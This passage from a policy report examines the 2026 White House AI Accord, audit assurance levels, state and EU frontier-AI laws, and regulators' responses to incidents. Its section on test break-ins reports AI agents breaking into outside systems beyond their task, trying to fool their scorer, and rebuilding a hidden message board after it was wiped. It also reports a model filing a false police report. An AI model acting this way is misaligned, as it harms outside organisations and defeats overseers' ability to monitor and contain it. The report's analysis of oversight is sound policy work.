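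The Accord also moved more slowly than the signing suggested. It had no deadlines at first, and the White House announced some only after officials met the companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing.

### What the companies will do, and what they aim to do

The White House statement about the December meeting was firmer about some steps than others. The table is based on a Reuters report that appeared on CNA (2026) and in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

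| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" do it |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" do it |
| Announce a process for putting technical controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" do it |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed to" it |
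| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to" do it |

A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day has broken an agreement. Missing the February target for a board committee meeting would not break the agreement, because "will aim to" promises only an effort. "Agreed to" also deserves some caution because it is Reuters' wording. Reuters quotes the White House directly for "committed to" and "will aim to".

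Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a newly hired auditor may have no agreed standards to measure the controls against. An auditor who started on 31 December would have at most 31 days before the target date for the board committee, so the committee could meet on time without a finished audit. No deadline for completing an audit has been announced.

The companies have until 31 December to announce a process for implementing the technical controls. They could meet that deadline well before any of the controls work.

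It is also unclear whether a company can count an evaluator it already works with. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic could presumably name METR. OpenAI linked its four embedded assessments to the Accord, but each covers only part of what the company does, and the Accord requires an assessment of the controls as a whole.

### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. El Cronista reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

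*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. It therefore has no power of its own to fine a signatory, demand its records or stop a release. El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

The task force has since taken on following up the promises. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulation. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways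 around a model's safeguards). The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Without them, the task force has no penalty of its own to back up the warning.

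The officials still have the powers of their own offices. Crowell & Moring describes regulators, including Ferguson's FTC, as increasingly aggressive in investigating AI companies, and Commerce has its export controls. A company that ignored Clayton would probably worry more about these agencies than about the task force, though nobody has published what the agencies would treat as a breach of the Accord.

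Clayton has compared the task with financial regulation, in which the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that both regulators can punish firms that break the rules, so banks have a reason to take those discussions seriously.

### What makes an audit informative

An outside audit can reveal almost nothing about how safe a company is. How much it reveals depends first on what the auditor measures the company against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

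The Accord's wording, "operating as intended", is much closer to compliance. If a company intends its monitoring system to cover half of its internal agents, an auditor who confirms this coverage can report that the system works as intended. The unmonitored agents could still break into somebody's servers unnoticed.

The compliance study also sets out the choices anyone commissioning a review has to make: who conducts it, which information they may use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose outside the company, when they do it, and how a bad result should affect development and deployment. The Accord only partly settles who conducts the review, by requiring someone independent and external. It barely addresses the effect of a bad result, since directors must ensure that the company fixes problems, but development and deployment don't have to wait for the fixes.

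An auditor's independence can be hard to judge when the company being audited pays for the audit. The Accord does not define independence, so even Accenture might qualify as Anthropic's auditor, despite their joint business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, and want someone other than the audited company to pay for the stricter levels of audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government approval of its standards would give this body its legitimacy.

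Access and time determine how confident an auditor can be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote tests of several model versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
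| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews, models without safeguards | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
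| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

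The costs are loose estimates and may be too low. The credits that METR and Redwood used in the Hugging Face investigation were alone within the range for a whole AAL-1 audit, though they had an unusual amount of material to analyse. Even several million dollars a year would be a minor expense for companies of this size, so cost is a poor reason for any of the six to stop at AAL-1. Finding enough qualified auditors is probably harder than paying for them.

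An audit can also go out of date within days. A developer might change a classifier, connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter for some customers, and each change can alter how easily someone could misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to specify the model version and safeguards it covers, and to expire when either changes. An audit of Fable 5's safeguards in early June would have needed updating on 1 July, when the model returned with a new classifier.

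The public also has to learn the result of an audit. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, boards would get the full report, and everyone else would get at least a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company could correct factual errors before the report's release but not change the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors can. The Accord provides for reports to the board committee but not to the public.

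### Two auditors, one release

Suppose a developer has given a cyber-capable model to 200 approved organisations and sells a version with stronger safeguards to everyone else. Two auditors examine the release. The document auditor reads policies and reports supplied by the developer. The testing auditor can also inspect logs and approval files, interview staff and run tests on both versions.

| The developer's claim | Document auditor | Testing auditor |
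|---|---|---|
| We had a vetting policy before the release | Can confirm that a policy with an earlier date exists | Can also check when staff began using it |
| Every approved organisation met the policy | Can only repeat the claim | Can check a sample of approval files |
| Our safeguards block a known bypass more than 99% of the time | Can check that the developer's report contains this figure | Can repeat the test and try other bypasses |
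| Customers get the version that we tested | Can only repeat the claim | Can compare the two versions |
| Nobody outside the approved organisations has used the restricted model | Can only repeat the claim | Can look for suspicious accounts, but cannot rule out access that the logs do not show |

The testing auditor's conclusions still have limits, but it can put numbers on some of them. Say that 10 of the 200 organisations should have failed the vetting. If the auditor picks $n$ files at random and recognises a bad one when it sees it, the chance of missing all ten is

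$$P=\binom{190}{n}\Big/\binom{200}{n}.$$

With 30 files, the auditor would miss them all 19% of the time, and with 60 files, about 3% of the time. Reading the larger sample takes a few more days but makes the conclusion much stronger. Readers can judge how strong it is only if the auditor publishes the sample size.

The same calculation applies to the bypass. If the safeguards failed to stop it 1% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts would all be blocked. An auditor whose 300 attempts were all blocked could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate for that bypass was below 1%. This test would take little effort and would check Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5's new classifier. It would not measure how well the safeguards stop bypasses that nobody has thought of yet.

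The claim about unauthorised users is the hardest to support. For example, an auditor investigating the reported misuse of Mythos Preview in April might have needed a supplier's logs as well as Anthropic's.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the testing auditor works at about AAL-2. The document auditor does not reach AAL-1, because that level includes tests of the model. The Accord does not specify how deep the assessment must go, so a company could argue that hiring either auditor by 31 December kept its promise. Neither auditor could say whether the developer should have released the model, because none of the five claims is about that.

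### The five questions applied to the Accord

The December dates improve the Accord's answers to the five accountability questions, but mostly on the question of deadlines.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Partly. It names four layers, but sets no standard for the controls and does not define an independent auditor. |
| Is it dated? | Since December, for hiring the auditor and setting minimum standards. There is no date for a completed audit. |
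| Can outsiders see whether a company kept it? | Partly. The companies are to announce their process for technical controls by 31 December, but they do not have to publish an auditor's findings. |
| Does someone independent check? | An outside auditor checks the controls. A committee of the company's own board reviews its compliance with the Accord. |
| Is it costly to break? | There is no penalty. The cost depends on embarrassment and on how officials use powers they have under other laws. |

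The Accord is still better than the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, because those did not provide for an outsider to check a company's controls as a whole. Some states now require audits by law, so a company that skips one there risks legal consequences as well as embarrassment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a stricter test, which requires a named person who answers for each decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested. The Accord now has dates but relies on a committee for the rest. Its auditor can report a dangerous failure but cannot delay a release because of it.

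The Accord's least important terms are therefore the easiest to enforce. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, journalists will ask why and the White House will probably notice. But a company that hires an auditor, lets it read only selected documents and shows the report only to its directors may still have kept every promise that had a deadline.

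## Laws, regulators and legislators

A company that breaks the White House Accord risks embarrassment and officials' displeasure. Breaking the same promise can bring a legal penalty if a statute requires it, a contract contains it, or a regulator treats the breach as deception. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. US and EU authorities were investigating the summer 2026 AI break-ins but had not penalised anyone.

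### How a promise becomes enforceable

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps: first a company publishes who can stop a release, then it signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and finally a law keeps the arrangement in place. The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 could not stop a release, so those companies had not reached the second step.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their own promises legally binding. If a covered developer promises in its framework to re-test models every six months, as Microsoft does, it breaks the law by skipping a test. But developers write their own frameworks, and California's attorney general has very little to enforce if a developer promises only to "strive" for better safeguards.

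A contract can be more exact because both sides negotiate the wording. OpenAI's terms for approved organisations, for example, specify who pays if a customer's breach leads to a lawsuit. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract. If a developer broke a promise to its evaluator to repair a faulty monitor, and the developer's agents later attacked a hospital, the hospital could not normally sue over that promise.

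The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs no new statute to act against AI developers that deceive customers. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the FTC has used this power against companies that did not take reasonable steps to protect customers' data. If a developer told customers that its safeguards blocked a bypass 99% of the time when its own tests had shown 80%, the FTC could argue that the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks it. Deception is easiest to prove when a company has made a definite factual claim, which gives companies a reason to make fewer such claims.

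### What the statutes require

The table compares SB 53 as signed, New York's RAISE Act as amended after its signing, and the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above similar computing and revenue thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations |
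| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training content |
| What they must report to government | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
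| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's 3% maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California's fine would barely affect a large developer's finances, so SB 53's main effect probably comes from publicity and from the lawsuit itself.

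New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. A developer in either state can therefore publish its framework, report its incidents on time and still release a model it found dangerous in its own tests, unless its framework commits it to hold the model back.

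Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas a company can meet the Accord's first deadline just by hiring an auditor. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, concerned the auditors themselves. SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a good reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to report their misconduct, but it did not require developers to hire good auditors.

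The EU rules also apply to some developers that never signed the Accord. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, so the rules can cover a Chinese open-weight model on the EU market. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded the files would still have them. Models released before August 2025 have a transition period.

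Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The code sets firmer deadlines than the Act, such as requiring companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it.

### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered outside companies' systems. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts and found three such incidents, and later a fourth.

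According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, the first three incidents happened because Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured the test, giving Claude real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Claude got into three organisations' systems through weak passwords and poorly protected services. These attacks were simple, so the incidents are better evidence of how the test was run than of Claude's skill. The count comes from Anthropic's own review and may be incomplete, since a first search missed the fourth case.

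Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, named Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as OpenAI and Anthropic when she described such incidents in October. Because so many organisations were involved, the most likely explanation is a weakness in how the whole industry tests cyber-capable models.

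The next table shows three delays. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's incident report and press coverage of it. The dates for the three organisations come mainly from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives the month of the false police report, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentioned the false report in mid-October.

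| Incident | Earliest event | Developer understood it | Public learned of it | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April | Between 20 and 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false homicide report | July | By mid-October | By mid-October | 2 to 3½ months |

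Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, say that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins within ten days of starting to look for them. Nearly all of the delay came before the search began, as in the Australian Medicare breach. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July would therefore have met California's 15-day deadline, even though the first break-in was in April.

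SB 53 might not have required a report. Under its definition, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Harm from an unsupervised cyberattack counts if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even when no one is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attempt by OpenAI's agents to fool their scorer might meet this condition, but Claude's use of weak passwords probably does not.

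### The federal practices for test incidents

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October fits these incidents better. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance covers AI agents that undermine their operator's rules or safeguards without being instructed to. Its ten practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

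Confirming containment could have made a difference at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company wiped its agents' secret message board and rebuilt the service they had used, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

The practices are voluntary, so a developer that ignores them faces no penalty. President Trump's task force, which has no penalties of its own, has also told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. Infobae also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had been late with some earlier notices.

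Officials also disagree with some researchers about what happened. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That is plausible for Anthropic's first three incidents, in which Claude was supposed to attack simulated targets. His account does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the outside investigators found that the agents knew the attack was beyond their task. The disagreement matters legally because an incident in which an agent followed instructions may fall outside the federal practices, but the developer is easier to blame for it.

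### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

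By 4 November the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law or set a public date for the testimony. Its request for marketing materials suggests it may compare what the companies told customers with their records. A deception case could still be difficult, because the break-ins mostly harmed outside organisations rather than the developers' customers. Ferguson has suggested more broadly that developers should be liable for any harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks.

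On the day of the demand for testimony, Anthropic filed to go public, and it warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Going public would make Anthropic's safety claims easier to enforce, because shareholders can sue over materially misleading statements.

### The EU's information requests

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more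 than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

The Commission then asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed mandatory incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

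The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. The Commission has imposed no penalty, and a spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Formal proceedings would test whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

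The companies have a reasonable argument, because an exemption for testing is of little use if it ends whenever a test goes wrong. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from both development and use. The Commission's strongest case may be that the companies assessed the risks of their testing badly, which Bloomberg's sources also mention. No court has ruled on either argument yet.

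### Senator Hawley and the next Congress

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach. He said the company was reckless to continue testing after it detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that other senators sent separate questions. A company faces no penalty for refusing to answer a senator's letter, and Congress cannot fine it for a breach.

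Hawley also held a subcommittee hearing on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and companies to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

At the hearing, Hawley called for companies to pay for the harm their agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his proposed bill, which would make developers liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of criminal conduct and did not create reasonable safeguards. It was unclear when he would introduce the bill.

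Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his subcommittee chair. Companies have not always cooperated without subpoenas. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records* reports that major companies have ignored congressional investigators or not provided documents over the past two years.

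### Attempts to override state law

No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier developers or overrides the state laws that do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state laws through the executive branch. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

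EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power, and no court has settled the question. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so pressure can weaken a state law even if no court tests the legal argument behind that pressure.

The White House has also opposed bills before they became law. In February it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

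Congress has discussed giving AI companies relief from state laws in return for accepting some federal duties. A bipartisan House draft bill in June proposed to override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

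Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the act covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of state laws on frontier models.

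On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of this. Federal law would set a minimum standard, and more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill expires with the current Congress unless it passes by 3 January, so the new Congress will probably have to start again.

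A single national standard would help companies that operate in every state. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a better argument against a broad consumer law than against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fiefia objected on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The past year supports his point, since Mythos Preview, the Fable 5 order and the break-ins all came within about four months.

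### Would binding rules slow defenders or discourage candour?

Senator Richard Blumenthal made the main argument for binding rules at Hawley's hearing, when he said that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by the Accord. A law would also bind competitors, which addresses the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders separately renewed their calls for stricter rules on 30 November. Their support does not prove that a particular rule is good, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can.

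Existing state laws require documents and reports, but nobody has to approve a release. They should therefore do very little to keep new models from the people who repair software, a concern critics have raised about regulation. Informal government power has delayed access more so far. Under the Fable 5 order, which involved no frontier safety statute, vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

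The business group Leadership Now Project wants Congress to create a power to halt deployment. Such a power could cause similar delays, but legislators could reduce them by letting approved defenders keep their access when officials stop general release.

Liability is more likely to hurt defenders. Any cyber-capable model can help commit a crime, so under Hawley's proposal a developer's criminal exposure would depend mostly on whether its safeguards were "reasonable". A cautious developer would probably make its models refuse more dual-use requests. The best models could then again refuse to help companies like Hugging Face during an attack. Users might also avoid legitimate penetration testing if they feared prosecution for a mistake. The law could limit this by stating that identity checks and monitoring count as reasonable safeguards for approved users.

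The worry that inquiries will discourage candour is well founded. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts, published what it found, and is now answering questions from the FTC and the Commission. A developer that had not searched its transcripts would have had less to disclose. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach without a fee, and the FTC has included METR in its inquiry. If regulators mainly pursue companies that report their own incidents, others will learn to keep poorer records.

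Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for prompt and complete reports while punishing concealment and late notice. It would also need to require active monitoring, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by not looking for problems. Victims should keep their right to compensation, since a company whose servers an agent has damaged still has to pay for repairs even if the developer reports the damage honestly.
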